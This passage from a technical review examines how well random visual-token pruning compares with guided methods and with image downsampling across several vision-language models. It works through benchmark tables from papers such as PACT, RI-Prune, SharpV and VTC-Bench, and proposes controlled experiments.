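DivPrune's advantage over random pruning is smaller in the models that merge patches, although it was expected to be larger. It falls from 7.2 points on LLaVA-1.5 to 5.5 on InternVL3 and 3.7 on Qwen2.5-VL. DivPrune avoids most of the loss from random pruning on LLaVA-1.5, but only about a sixth of the loss on Qwen2.5-VL. These results are closer to what we would expect if merging made every token about equally informative.

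On OCRBench, the gap doesn't widen either as a share of the unpruned score. With 77.8% of visual tokens removed, DivPrune beats random pruning by 5.7 points on LLaVA-1.5, or 19% of the unpruned score, and by 11.9 points on Qwen2.5-VL, or 15%.

Attention can also be informative even when random pruning matches FastV, as the reversed version of FastV already suggested on LLaVA-1.5. Song and colleagues tested this by *removing* the most-attended tokens from a model with 576 visual tokens. With 192 tokens left, the GQA score fell from 61.9 to 50.4, but only to 60.1 when they removed tokens at random. With 64 left, the scores were 38.7 and 55.2. The most-attended tokens therefore included ones that the model needed, although keeping only the most-attended tokens makes a poor selection. The same removal test on Qwen2.5-VL would help explain why FastV fails there.

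### Does LLaVA-1.5 have less to lose?

LLaVA-1.5 may only appear to have more headroom for pruning because it does poorly on text-heavy questions even with all its tokens, so it has few correct answers to lose.

SEED-Bench-2-Plus, a benchmark of questions about charts, maps and web pages, is the clearest case. LLaVA-1.5 scores 38.8 on it without pruning, and guessing among four options gives 25. Randomly pruning 88.9% of visual tokens lowers LLaVA-1.5's score by 3.4%, InternVL3's by 25.2% and Qwen2.5-VL's by 31.0%. Subtracting 25 from the scores before and after pruning raises these losses to 9%, 39% and 48%. LLaVA-1.5's loss therefore looks small partly because its score is close to the guessing level, but this doesn't fully explain the gap between it and the other two models.

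A more direct test uses VTW, which removes all visual tokens partway through the language model. At the setting labelled 66.7%, it leaves LLaVA-1.5 almost unable to answer from the image. POPE falls from 80.1 to 4.9 and OCRBench from 30.2 to 0.9. Yet SEED-Bench-2-Plus falls only from 38.8 to 36.9 and ScienceQA from 68.2 to 63.1. LLaVA-1.5 can evidently get most of its score on these two datasets with very little help from the image, so scores on them hardly measure how well it tolerates pruning.

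On the other three datasets, MME, MMBench and POPE, randomly removing 88.9% of the tokens causes a mean loss of 11.8% for LLaVA-1.5, 12.0% for InternVL3 and 19.1% for Qwen2.5-VL. InternVL3's extra loss in the five-dataset comparison therefore came almost entirely from the two datasets on which LLaVA-1.5 barely uses the image. When 66.7% of the tokens are removed, the losses are about 1%, 7% and 9%, respectively. LLaVA-1.5's limited use of the image on those two datasets thus explains the gap between it and InternVL3 under heavy pruning, but not under lighter pruning, and it doesn't explain the gap between LLaVA-1.5 and Qwen2.5-VL at either level.

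OCRBench questions are open-ended, so guessing earns almost nothing. Randomly pruning 88.9% of visual tokens reduces LLaVA-1.5's score from 30.2 to 19.1 (a 37% loss) and Qwen2.5-VL's from 78.3 to 31.7 (a 60% loss). Pruned Qwen2.5-VL still scores slightly higher than unpruned LLaVA-1.5. The text that LLaVA-1.5 can read at 336×336 pixels is presumably large and easy to read, so it should also survive pruning better. Scoring Qwen2.5-VL only on the questions that LLaVA-1.5 answers correctly would separate the effect of question difficulty from that of token merging.

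The number of tokens is a further difference, and a large one. For a 640×480 photograph, InternVL's tiling rule gives 4×3 tiles and 3,328 tokens if the limit is 12 tiles, and 3×2 tiles and 1,792 tokens if the limit is six. Peng and colleagues do not state their limit. The same pruning ratio leaves very different inputs:

| Model | Tokens for a 640×480 photograph | Left after removing 88.9% |
|---|---|---|
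| LLaVA-1.5 | 576 | 64 |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 391 | 43 |
| InternVL3, up to 6 tiles | 1,792 | 199 |
| InternVL3, up to 12 tiles | 3,328 | 370 |

POPE consists largely of photographs about this size. Random pruning at 88.9% lowers InternVL3's POPE score by 4.4% and Qwen2.5-VL's by 16.1%. This gap is expected from these token counts, since InternVL3 keeps at least four times as many tokens. InternVL3 also gets an enlarged copy of the photograph, in which neighbouring tokens are more alike.

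The three models also differ in their vision encoders, language models and training data. Merging can't be the main reason for the differences in this comparison, because Qwen2.5-VL and InternVL3 merge tokens to the same degree but differ more on the three image-dependent datasets than InternVL3 and LLaVA-1.5 do. Isolating the effect of merging would require training one model with it and one without, on the same data and at the same resolution.

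### Position numbers, missing class tokens and other traps

A pruning routine written for LLaVA-1.5 can run on a newer model without an error message and still give wrong results.

Pruning Qwen2.5-VL requires care with the row and column numbers of the visual tokens. For pruning at layer 2, Peng and colleagues write that they truncate the position numbers and the attention mask to match the reduced token count. This could mean selecting the entries of the kept tokens, which preserves the layout, or taking the first entries from the list, which gives badly wrong positions. A 640×480 photograph has 23 merged tokens per row, so after pruning to 43 tokens, the first 43 entries would place all of them in the top two rows of the picture.

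*How Much Can We Prune?* describes a safer procedure for Qwen3-VL. It puts the kept tokens back in their original order, then shortens the sequence, masks and position information to match. An exact test of the deletion code is to compare it with a run that keeps the rejected tokens but hides them from all the others with an attention mask, leaving every position number unchanged. Both runs should produce the same answers, apart from rounding. If the answers differ, the deletion code has changed something besides the token set.

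*Balancing Saliency and Coverage* (Lee, Jung and colleagues, 2026) introduces PromPrune, which divides its budget between salient and diverse tokens according to how concentrated the image's content is. The paper tests it on Qwen2.5-VL-7B with 1,296 tokens per image. Keeping 512 of them lowers GQA from 61.0 to 50.3 with VisPruner, 50.0 with DivPrune and 50.4 with PromPrune, but barely affects ScienceQA and MMBench. Cutting further to 128 tokens lowers GQA by only about six more points. On LLaVA-NeXT, the same three methods lose at most 1.5 points on GQA when they keep 22% of the tokens. The similar losses of about 11 points on Qwen2.5-VL suggest a shared cause, perhaps in the handling of positions or the form of the answers, but the scores alone can't identify it.

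Another problem is that VisPruner and similar methods rank patches by the attention they receive from the class token, an extra vector that CLIP's encoder uses to summarise the whole image. Qwen2.5-VL's encoder has no class token, so Lee and colleagues use the average attention a patch receives from all patches instead. *When Text Matters (2026)* makes a similar substitution for Qwen. For LLaVA-OneVision it uses class-token attention, although the SigLIP encoder in the 2024 release has no class token either, so it matters which release was tested.

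A class token gathers what is useful for describing the image, while the substitute, an average over patches, also counts attention between similar neighbouring patches. Most layers in Qwen2.5-VL's encoder also use window attention. In these layers, the attention each patch gives out sums to one and stays within its window, so every window receives the same average attention per patch, whether it shows a face or a blank wall. The resulting scores can rank patches within a window, but they can't indicate which window matters more. A pruning routine therefore needs scores from a layer with full attention, and it has to combine them over each 2×2 block before ranking merged tokens.

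InternVL3.5 does have a class token, but the choice of layer matters there too. For one image, *CAR* found that the class token itself received 3% of the encoder's attention at layer 10, 19% at layer 12 and 36% at layer 23. The most-attended 1% of patches received 4%, 8% and 25% at those layers. These patches may not show anything important, but a score from a late layer would rank them highest.

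Because of these differences, the same method name can refer to different procedures on different models. If VisPruner beats random pruning on LLaVA-1.5 but falls behind it on Qwen2.5-VL, the cause could be the merged tokens or the replacement score. Neither random pruning nor DivPrune uses attention scores, so a comparison between these two transfers better across models.

Peng and colleagues report that a complete MME run on InternVL3-8B takes 761 seconds without pruning. At 88.9% pruning, it takes 491 seconds with Random-Pre, 497 with FastV and 469 with DivPrune. Choosing the tokens takes 0.11 seconds in total for Random-Pre and 0.32 for DivPrune, so random pruning saves no noticeable time over DivPrune. FastV's time may be too low and needs checking. The program gets attention weights in a separate forward pass, saves them to a file and loads them for pruning, and a full extra pass is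 unlikely to fit into the reported time.

### Random controls in other papers

*When Token Pruning is Worse than Random (2025)* also tests random pruning on Qwen2.5-VL-7B and varies the layer at which tokens are deleted. Guided methods no longer beat random pruning at layer 21 and later on MME, or at layer 24 and later on TextVQA. Guided selection may still help in earlier layers, which is consistent with the small leads of DivPrune and DART in UniPruneBench.

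Most newer comparisons use only guided methods, and a weak baseline can make a new method look strong. *Capturing Token Tendencies for Training-Free Token Pruning in Multimodal Large Language Models* (Ma, Ji and colleagues, 2026) tracks how each token's attention changes over several layers and restores tokens whose attention is rising. On Qwen2.5-VL, this method scores 66.2 on MMBench, compared with 51.6 for keeping the most-attended tokens. That baseline score is close to FastV's 53.2 in UniPruneBench with 88.9% of tokens removed, where Random-Intra scores 68.3. The paper gives neither the pruning ratio nor the unpruned score, so its results aren't directly comparable with UniPruneBench's. But beating attention-based pruning on Qwen2.5-VL doesn't establish that the method beats random pruning.

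Lee and colleagues compare PromPrune with a stronger baseline, DivPrune, and their margin is correspondingly smaller. With 128 of 1,296 tokens, PromPrune retains 87.9% and DivPrune 86.5%. They also report no results for random pruning. On the four datasets they share with UniPruneBench (MME, MMBench, ScienceQA and POPE), DivPrune loses about 9% in their tests with 9.9% of the tokens kept, but 15% in UniPruneBench with 11.1% kept. Their fixed input of 1,296 tokens, which enlarges small photographs, probably accounts for part of the difference, though the two papers also use different evaluation programs.

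*From Token Importance to Conditional Removability* tests two later releases, Qwen3.5-9B and InternVL3.5-8B, starting both with 1,024 visual tokens and pruning both to the same final counts, from 256 down to 64. A random control in such a design would compare the two families without the fourfold or eightfold difference in tokens that affects UniPruneBench.

Random pruning seems least likely to keep up with guided pruning when very few tokens remain. *Disagree to Prune* keeps 2.5% of the visual tokens in the larger InternVL3-78B. Its method, PRUDENT, uses a small vision-language model to help decide how to allocate the tokens. The table shows four of the methods the paper compares.

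| Method, 2.5% of tokens kept | GQA | OCRBench | DocVQA | InfoVQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unpruned | 64.9 | 82.4 | 92.2 | 72.6 |
| FastV | 38.4 | 3.9 | 11.1 | 26.3 |
| MMTok | 53.6 | 10.7 | 14.6 | 26.9 |
| CDPruner | 48.8 | 18.7 | 20.8 | 28.3 |
| PRUDENT | 62.7 | 67.7 | 84.6 | 55.6 |

On GQA's everyday scenes, MMTok still retains 83% of the unpruned score. On scanned documents (DocVQA), it retains 16%, while PRUDENT retains 92%. A document's text occupies particular parts of the page, so a method that finds them can discard nearly everything else. The comparison does not include random pruning, but a uniform sample of one token in 40 would miss most of any given line of text.

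InfoVQA, which asks about infographics, also has a score floor. Six of the nine methods in the full comparison score between 26.3 and 28.3 on it, although their OCRBench scores range from 2.6 to 18.7. The model can apparently reach about 27 while reading very little, so a method that retains 37% of the InfoVQA score may still leave the model almost unable to read the image.

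## Test LLaVA-OneVision separately for single images, several images and video

LLaVA-OneVision allows a cleaner test than a comparison between model families because the same weights handle compressed and uncompressed input. The model pools each video frame from 729 tokens to 196, but it does not pool single images of up to nine crops or the images in a multi-image prompt. If built-in compression removes redundant tokens that pruning would otherwise remove, the model should tolerate less pruning on video than on single images.

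Pooling reduces only the redundancy within a crop or frame, where neighbouring tokens may describe the same surface. Single images also have redundancy between views, because the base image repeats the content of the crops at lower resolution. The base image accounts for half of the tokens with one crop, a fifth with 2×2 crops and a tenth with 3×3. Video also has redundancy between frames, because a still background repeats across them.

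Repetition between frames could affect how much pruning video tolerates more than pooling does. If an object occupies one token in each of 32 frames and random pruning keeps 10% of the tokens, the probability that at least one of the object's tokens survives is 1 − 0.9³², or about 97%. The probability falls to 10% if the object appears in only one frame. Video could therefore tolerate heavy random pruning, except on questions about brief events, even if pooling had removed all the redundancy within each frame.

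### PACT: much headroom, no random control

Dhouib, Buscaldi and colleagues, in *PACT* (2025), reduce the visual tokens at layer 4 of LLaVA-OneVision-7B's language model, in two steps. The pruning step uses the query and key vectors from which attention scores are computed. It averages the queries of all visual tokens into one global query, then gives token i the score

sᵢ = (mean over heads of softmax(kᵢ · Q_global)) × ‖hᵢ‖,

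where kᵢ is the token's key and ‖hᵢ‖ the length of its internal vector. The lowest-scoring tokens drop out. The score doesn't use the question or require the full attention matrix, so the method works with FlashAttention.

The clustering step goes through the remaining tokens, starting with those that have the most similar neighbours. A token becomes a cluster centre if its key is farther than a set distance from every existing centre. All other tokens join their nearest centre, and tokens pruned earlier can rejoin if they lie within 1.5 times that distance of a centre. PACT then averages each cluster into one token, which takes the centre's position number. Its results therefore measure how much further pruning and merging together can reduce the number of tokens.

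Dhouib and colleagues report that PACT causes a negligible performance loss when it removes half of the visual tokens and a 1.4% loss when it removes 71.3%. FastV can remove 50% with the same 1.4% loss. PACT raises throughput to 2.25 times that of the unpruned model and cuts peak memory from 27.4 to 19.05 GB. FastV increases peak memory to 30.4 GB because it has to compute attention scores.

The next table groups PACT's 24 benchmarks by input type and gives the mean score retention for each group, calculated from the individual scores. The methods remove 69% to 76% of the tokens, depending on the benchmark. VTW's token count matches that of the other methods when averaged over all layers.

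| Input | Benchmarks | PACT | FastV | VTW |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single images with text or diagrams | 5 | 97.4% | 94.8% | 36.7% |
| Other single images | 11 | 98.6% | 94.3% | 70.9% |
| Several images | 2 | 99.0% | 94.1% | 67.2% |
| Video | 6 | 99.9% | 97.6% | 74.9% |

Video loses the least, although it is the only input that is always pooled. This goes against the headroom prediction, but the VTW column suggests a partial explanation. When the later layers receive no visual tokens, the model keeps three quarters of its score on video and about a third on text and diagrams. Evidently, some video questions need little visual detail, or the model can guess the answer.

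Comparing documents with charts gives another rough check, because a scanned page usually needs enough crops to trigger pooling, while most charts are probably small enough to avoid it. PACT retains 97.9% on DocVQA and 96.7% on ChartQA, so there is no sign that the pooled documents leave less room for further pruning. However, the questions in the two benchmarks differ too much for this to be a proper test.

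The appendix to *PACT* tests the method's pruning and clustering steps separately on 13 of the benchmarks, with about 70% of the tokens removed. On average across these benchmarks, pruning alone retains 96.8% of the original score, clustering alone 96.9% and both together 98.2%. Pruning alone does better than clustering alone on DocVQA (85.3 against 82.5), perhaps because clustering averages tokens, which blurs small print. On LLaVA-Interleave, a multi-image benchmark, pruning alone lowers the score from 64.1 to 57.1, while clustering alone lowers it only to 62.6.

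FastV does much better here than on LLaVA-1.5, where Wen and colleagues measured 89.8% retention with 75% of tokens removed. Besides the larger number of tokens, a different version of the score may explain this. Dhouib and colleagues show that the version that averages over all tokens favours early ones, because more of the sequence can attend to them. The version Wen and colleagues tested favoured late tokens. If the base image comes before the crops, as in LLaVA-derived code, favouring early tokens would preserve a coarse view of the whole picture instead of its bottom edge.

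PACT compares its method with FastV, VTW, ToMe (which gradually merges similar tokens) and several clustering algorithms, but not with random pruning, uniform sampling or simple pooling. The results therefore show that single images allow considerable further pruning, but not whether random pruning would work as well.

The position numbers in a random control are worth checking, because faulty ones could make it fail on documents whichever tokens it kept. In an ablation of the clustering step at 60% reduction, Dhouib and colleagues ordered the merged tokens by their average position and numbered them consecutively. DocVQA fell from 84.7 to 28.2 and ChartQA from 76.0 to 24.8, while VideoMME rose from 57.4 to 58.0. The reordering, as well as the numbering, may have contributed to the drops.

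PACT also covers InternVL2-8B, reducing the tokens at layer 7. With about 70% of the tokens removed, PACT retains 98.3% of the original performance on average over 14 benchmarks, and FastV retains 97.6%. These losses are much smaller than those in UniPruneBench for InternVL3, but the tokens pass through more layers before the reduction, and the 14 benchmarks leave out DocVQA, ChartQA, InfographicVQA and TextVQA.

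### RI-Prune: several images, several equally good methods

Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *RI-Prune*, a different group from the one behind PromPrune, designed a method for prompts with several images. It scores each visual token by adding three standardised measures:

- its highest similarity to any word token of the question
- its highest similarity to a region of another image, where each image is summarised as 16 averaged chunks
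- its fit with a chunk of its own image, weighted towards chunks that few tokens match

RI-Prune divides the token budget almost equally among the images and deletes the remaining tokens before they reach the language model. Lee and colleagues compare it with DivPrune, SCOPE (which combines salience with coverage) and other guided methods. The table shows LLaVA-OneVision-7B's average score on four multi-image benchmarks, which is 50.3 without pruning.

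| Method | 5,000 tokens | 3,300 tokens | 1,700 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| RI-Prune | 48.7 | 46.8 | 45.4 |
| DivPrune | 48.4 | 46.4 | 45.7 |
| SCOPE | 48.4 | 47.0 | 45.2 |
| VisionZip | 48.4 | 47.0 | 45.7 |
| FastV | 38.0 | 36.3 | 33.8 |

RI-Prune leads only at the largest budget, by 0.3 points. Four methods with different selection rules stay within 0.6 points of each other at every budget. Such close scores are consistent with many tokens being interchangeable, in which case random pruning might do nearly as well. Lee and colleagues didn't test random pruning on this model.

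The paper also doesn't report how many tokens LLaVA-OneVision had before pruning, so the share kept is unknown. At 729 tokens per image, a budget of 5,000 would hold six complete images, and a question with six or fewer would need no pruning. Yet FastV loses a quarter of the score at that budget. Either the prompts contained many images or, more likely, the evaluation split each image into crops, as the paper's description of the model suggests. Cropping would depart from the format LLaVA-OneVision was trained on for several images.

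PACT and RI-Prune also appear to use different set-ups for MuirBench. The unpruned model scores 42.0 in PACT and 36.1 in RI-Prune. FastV retains 97% of the unpruned score in PACT with 71% of the tokens removed, but only 82% in RI-Prune with the 5,000-token budget. FastV results on LLaVA-OneVision are therefore hard to interpret without knowing the implementation and image settings.

For the Qwen models, Lee and colleagues do report the kept share. The next table gives score retention on the same four benchmarks.

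| Method | Qwen2.5-VL, 45.3% kept | Qwen2.5-VL, 23.5% | Qwen2.5-VL, 4.6% | Qwen3-VL, 23.5% | Qwen3-VL, 4.6% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RI-Prune | 97.5% | 96.2% | 80.4% | 96.4% | 93.1% |
| DivPrune | 97.4% | 94.3% | 76.8% | 86.9% | 78.4% |
| SCOPE | 96.1% | 90.8% | 77.1% | 95.2% | 85.4% |
| VisionZip | 90.9% | 86.7% | 74.2% | 92.3% | 84.2% |
| FastV | 92.5% | 90.1% | 71.2% | 89.5% | 76.1% |

The methods differ more here than on LLaVA-OneVision. DivPrune drops from second place on Qwen2.5-VL to last of these five methods on Qwen3-VL when 23.5% of the tokens remain.

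The only benchmark score for random pruning is on Qwen2.5-VL, with 4.6% of tokens kept across several images. It averages 40.1, or 64% of the unpruned score, compared with 44.9 for FastV, 48.4 for DivPrune and 50.7 for RI-Prune. Part of FastV's lead over random pruning may come from pruning later, since it uses 11.4 trillion operations per run and RI-Prune uses 7.9 trillion. The random result also needs checking because it comes from an ablation with the weights of all three measures set to zero, and a program that ranks tied scores may take tokens in a fixed order instead of at random.

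Lee and colleagues nevertheless conclude that attention-based methods barely improve on random selection. In a separate test, they measure how much each visual token changes the model's preference for the correct answer, either when it is the only one present or when it is the only one missing. They then add up the effects of the tokens a method keeps. By this measure, FastV and VisionZip gain little over random selection, although their benchmark scores are 4.8 and 6.7 points higher. The sum can mislead because it treats tokens as independent. When each token is tested alone, two duplicates both count in full, although keeping the second adds little.

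### Video: random selection within frames nearly matches guidance

In *Sharp Eyes and Memory for VideoLLMs*, Qin, Zou and colleagues (2025) compared their method, SharpV, with two random controls on pooled video. SharpV scores each token by how much it differs from the token at the same position in the previous frame and from the average of its own frame. It keeps about 32% of tokens overall, with more in frames that change more. One control keeps as many tokens in each frame as SharpV does but chooses them at random. The other chooses tokens at random from the whole video.

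| LLaVA-OneVision-7B, 32 frames | MVBench | VideoMME |
|---|---|---|
| Unpruned | 57.7 | 58.7 |
| SharpV, 32% kept | 58.2 | 59.5 |
| Random within frames, 32% | 56.9 | 58.6 |
| FastV, 30% | 56.3 | 56.4 |
| Random across the video, 32% | 44.2 | 44.0 |

Random selection within frames retains about 99% of the score and trails SharpV by 1.3 and 0.9 points. It also beats FastV, which the same paper tested in a separate experiment with the same unpruned scores. This is the closest evidence for parity on LLaVA-OneVision, but SharpV still decides how many tokens each frame gets. The lead over FastV is also uncertain, because *PruneVid* (2024) reports that FastV at 30% scores 57.2 on MVBench and 57.6 on VideoMME, close to the unpruned scores of 58.0 and 58.2.

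Qin and colleagues attribute the other random control's 14-point loss to the lack of frame-specific budgets, but that explanation is doubtful. Drawing 32% of tokens at random from the whole video leaves about 63 of the 196 in each frame, usually between 50 and 76, which is close to an equal share. DyCoke, which prunes at a uniform rate, scores 57.2 and 58.3 in the same paper with 30% of tokens kept. The loss more likely comes from the implementation, perhaps because the randomly drawn tokens were not put back in their original order. Shuffling tokens across the video would mix up the frames and lose the sequence of events, which shuffling within a frame would preserve.

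Comparing frame counts can show redundancy between frames without selecting tokens. *FoveaTree* (2026) starts LLaVA-OneVision-7B with 12,544 tokens, which is 64 frames of 196, and reports 58.56 on VideoMME without pruning. Qin and colleagues get 58.7 with 32 frames. The evaluations may differ in other ways, but doubling the frames apparently adds nothing on this benchmark. If so, half of the longer input could be dropped without a pruning method. Keeping 10% of the 12,544 tokens leaves 1,254, which is 20% of the 32-frame input.

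### The missing experiment

For single images, there appears to be no controlled comparison of random pruning with FastV and DivPrune on LLaVA-OneVision, including in PACT, RI-Prune and SharpV. The closest comparison is in *When Less is Enough*, but it omits FastV, DivPrune and the pooling.

A useful experiment would vary pooling while holding the picture and question constant. An image of 1152×1152 pixels has nine crops and a base image, or 7,290 tokens without pooling. Lowering the pooling threshold to 1,960 would leave 196 tokens per view. The model already knows grids of about this size from images with 36 crops, so the change should not be too unfamiliar. Random pruning, FastV and DivPrune would then each keep 50%, 25% and 11.1% of the tokens that enter the language model:

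| Kept share | Tokens without pooling | Tokens with pooling |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 7,290 | 1,960 |
| 50% | 3,645 | 980 |
| 25% | 1,823 | 490 |
| 11.1% | 810 | 218 |

Random pruning needs several draws, both before the language model and at FastV's layer. All methods should keep the vectors that mark row ends. The rest of the design can follow *Query-Aware vs. Query-Agnostic Training-Free Video Token Pruning in Multimodal LLMs* (Kothandaraman, Kumkel and Pytlarz, 2026), which tests 21 selection rules on the same frozen Qwen3-VL video tokens, with equal budgets and the same decoding settings, so only the choice of tokens differs.

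Small additions to the tests would help show where the redundancy comes from. Deleting the base image's tokens in one run and the same number of randomly chosen crop tokens in another would show how much the base image contributes as a second view. For video, keeping all the tokens in 8 of 32 frames can be compared with keeping a quarter of the tokens in every frame. Kothandaraman and colleagues also compute each token's similarity to its four neighbours and to the token at the same position in the previous frame. Reporting the two values separately would show whether a video's repetition is within frames or between them.

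Video frames also offer a way to test the effect of pooling without changing the threshold. Eight frames given as separate images get up to 729 tokens each, while the same frames given as a video get 196 each. If pooling removes redundancy, randomly pruning the same share of tokens should lower the score more in the video version, and DivPrune's lead over random pruning should grow. The model may handle the two prompt formats differently, so each version should be compared with its own unpruned score.

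## Test headroom without selecting tokens: lower resolution and trained compression

A model's score after pruning depends on how many tokens it needs and how well the method chooses them. Shrinking the image reduces the number of tokens without having to choose which to keep. Halving a photograph's width and height gives Qwen2-VL a quarter of the tokens, each covering four times the original area, so the whole picture is still there in less detail. If the model does better on the smaller image than on the same number of tokens selected from the full-size one, some of the loss from pruning comes from deleting tokens, not just from having fewer. Models trained to use fewer tokens give another estimate of headroom that doesn't depend on a selection rule.

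### Matching image size to the pruning ratio

Shrinking the input image is a useful test on Qwen2-VL, where fewer pixels produce fewer tokens. It is meaningless on LLaVA-1.5, which resizes every image to 336×336 pixels, so a shrunken photograph still produces 576 tokens and is only blurrier. LLaVA-NeXT has the same problem in set-ups like that of *Moving Beyond Diversity* (2026), which fixes its input at 672×672 pixels and 2,880 tokens.

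Liao, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Are We Using the Right Benchmark*, match the two kinds of reduction with the rule

1/D² = 1 − C,

where C is the share of tokens that pruning removes and D is the factor by which the image's width and height shrink. Removing 75% of the tokens corresponds to D = 2, and removing 88.89% to D = 3. A 1008×1008 image, for example, produces 1,296 tokens in Qwen2-VL. Shrinking it threefold gives 336×336 pixels and 144 tokens, the same number that a pruning method keeps when it removes 88.89% of 1,296.

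For most images, lowering the resolution only approximately matches the token count from pruning, because Qwen2-VL rounds each side to a multiple of 28 pixels. Shrinking a 640×480 photograph threefold on each side produces 48 tokens, while pruning to one ninth would leave 43.

The minimum image size can distort the comparison much more. Liao and colleagues set it to 3,136 pixels, or four tokens. With VLMEvalKit's minimum of 1,280 tokens, the processor would enlarge the downsampled image again, and the test would be as meaningless as on LLaVA-1.5. Even a four-token minimum favours downsampling at extreme ratios. Images in MMStar, a benchmark whose questions require looking at the image, average roughly 490×380 pixels, or about 240 tokens. Removing 99% leaves a pruning method two or three tokens, while the downsampled image keeps at least four.

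### Downsampling against four pruning methods

Liao and colleagues compared downsampling with four guided methods on Qwen2-VL-7B. The averages in the table are for score retention across eight benchmarks: GQA, MMBench in English and Chinese, MME, POPE, MMStar, OCRBench and ChartQA. The other columns are scores.

| Method | Average, 75% removed | OCRBench | ChartQA | Average, 88.89% removed | OCRBench | ChartQA |
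|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unpruned | 100% | 80.7 | 81.6 | 100% | 80.7 | 81.6 |
| Downsampling | 91.0% | 64.9 | 65.0 | 77.6% | 48.8 | 24.8 |
| VisionZip | 84.9% | 42.1 | 66.9 | 72.5% | 25.1 | 48.4 |
| DART | 83.9% | 52.5 | 52.7 | 71.6% | 41.0 | 30.8 |
| FastV | 83.2% | 42.0 | 58.1 | 70.2% | 25.9 | 32.9 |
| PruMerge+ | 82.7% | 33.9 | 56.2 | 71.0% | 22.2 | 44.2 |

Downsampling has the best average at both ratios, and it still leads when the text-reading benchmarks, OCRBench and ChartQA, are excluded. On the other six benchmarks, it retains 94.7% of the original performance with 75% of the tokens removed, while the pruning methods retain 90% to 92%. With 88.89% removed, downsampling retains 88% and the pruning methods about 81%. By this measure, Qwen2-VL can lose nearly three quarters of its tokens on general questions before retention falls below 95%.

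The order reverses on ChartQA at the stricter ratio. Lowering the resolution shrinks a 12-pixel-high digit to four pixels, making it and every other label of that size illegible. Pruning deletes some labels but leaves the rest sharp. Liao and colleagues see the reversal as evidence that guided methods preserve fine detail where it matters.

OCRBench doesn't fit that explanation, because downsampling beats all four methods on it at both ratios. The benchmark includes many close crops of single words. Shrinking such an image keeps the whole word, while pruning can remove letters. The minimum of four tokens may also help downsampling, since pruning at 88.89% would leave only one of the 12 tokens in a 168×56-pixel word image.

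Liao and colleagues did not test random pruning. The closest available figures are from UniPruneBench, where Qwen2.5-VL-7B retained 40% of its OCRBench score with random pruning and 52% with DivPrune after 88.9% of the tokens were removed. Downsampling retained 60% in Liao and colleagues' tests. The model versions and image limits differ, but random pruning would probably do worse than downsampling on Qwen2-VL.

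Some of downsampling's lead may come from errors in the pruning code that make pruning look worse than it is. Downsampling avoids these errors because a smaller image needs no changes to position IDs or attention masks. VisionZip also has to use a substitute for class-token attention on Qwen2-VL, whose vision encoder has no class token. All the scores come from single runs.

Downsampling also saves more time than DART. Running all eight benchmarks took 30,566 seconds with full-size images, 14,846 with images shrunk threefold and 24,094 with DART at the same token budget. The vision encoder is a likelier cause of the difference than the token-selection calculations Liao and colleagues cite, because DART has to encode the full-size image before it can discard any tokens.

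### Easy and hard questions

Liao and colleagues suspected that downsampling did well because many benchmark questions don't need fine detail. Their evaluation framework, VTC-Bench (unrelated to VTCBench), first drops the questions that Qwen2-VL gets wrong at full resolution. It then splits the rest into an easy group, which the model still answers correctly from the downsampled image, and a hard group, which it now gets wrong. The table gives the pruning methods' average accuracy on each group.

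| Method | Easy, 75% removed | Hard, 75% removed | Easy, 88.89% removed | Hard, 88.89% removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FastV | 85.3 | 51.1 | 77.8 | 38.9 |
| VisionZip | 87.2 | 49.8 | 78.6 | 43.4 |
| PruMerge+ | 84.6 | 50.7 | 78.0 | 41.3 |
| DART | 85.5 | 53.6 | 78.6 | 41.3 |

A typical hard question is which month is the wettest in a chart of twelve months, or how many types of fruit are in a bowl. The images in the two groups barely differ in size, brightness or contrast, so a method can't use these properties to predict which images need more tokens.

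With 88.89% of the tokens removed, the four methods score within 0.8 points of each other on the easy questions, so the choice of tokens hardly matters there. Random pruning may match guided methods on benchmarks such as GQA and MMBench more because their questions are easy than because the tokens are interchangeable. If so, it should keep up with guided methods on the easy group and fall behind on the hard one. Adding random pruning to VTC-Bench would test this.

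At this ratio, the methods also get more than a fifth of the easy questions wrong, although the model answered all of them correctly from a downsampled image with about as few tokens. This suggests that deleting tokens is itself harmful. The evidence is imperfect because the model answered some of the easy questions correctly by luck when given the downsampled image.

The hard group has the opposite bias. Downsampling scores zero on this group by construction, so any method with different errors would beat it, even one that was worse overall. Liao and colleagues nevertheless conclude that difficult questions require advanced compression methods, because those methods score well above downsampling on this group.

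If the benchmark were instead built from the questions FastV gets wrong, it would make downsampling look necessary. On OCRBench with 75% of the tokens removed, FastV correctly answers 29% of the questions that downsampling gets wrong. Judging from the overall scores, downsampling gets about 80% of the questions in the split right, and FastV gets 43% of those wrong. Downsampling would therefore correctly answer about 70% of the questions that FastV gets wrong.

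Comparing pruning methods with each other on the hard group is fairer, since none of them selected the questions. Still, it penalises any method whose errors resemble those of downsampling, such as one that averages neighbouring tokens. Random answers to POPE's yes/no questions would score 50% in the hard group, and FastV scores 46.8% at the stricter ratio. Some hard groups are also small. On MME at 75%, all four accuracies are consistent with a group of 71 questions, so FastV's lead over DART (78.9% against 67.6%) is probably eight questions.

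The framework also tests LLaVA-OneVision-7B, but on questions selected because Qwen2-VL found them hard. On the five benchmarks available for both models, with 88.89% of visual tokens removed, LLaVA-OneVision averages 51.6 with FastV, 62.6 with VisionZip and 63.9 with PruMerge+, while Qwen2-VL averages 41.1, 45.5 and 45.2. These averages are not comparable measures of headroom, both because of how the questions were selected and because LLaVA-OneVision can start with many more tokens. It can turn a 640×480 photograph into as many as 3,645 tokens, and a ninth of that is 405, slightly more than Qwen2-VL uses for the photograph without pruning.

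### Thumbnails and smaller video frames

InternVL's token count changes in jumps, so Liao's rule doesn't work for it. A simple alternative is to send only the 448×448 thumbnail, which always uses 256 tokens. *Disagree to Prune* tests this on InternVL3 but compares the thumbnail only with its own method, PRUDENT, at a smaller token budget. The next table compares the InternVL3-8B thumbnail results with the pruning results at 20%. The thumbnail's average retention was calculated for this report, over the same eight benchmarks as the other averages.

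| Input | DocVQA | ChartQA | TextVQA | GQA | Average of eight benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All tokens | 91.7 | 86.6 | 80.9 | 62.9 | 100% |
| Thumbnail only | 65.8 | 78.8 | 70.9 | 62.3 | 85.3% |
| FastV, 20% kept | 56.2 | 70.4 | 77.6 | 61.5 | 78.2% |
| CDPruner, 20% kept | 45.8 | 62.5 | 61.8 | 61.0 | 70.3% |
| PRUDENT, 20% kept | 90.6 | 84.1 | 81.5 | 63.1 | 98.2% |

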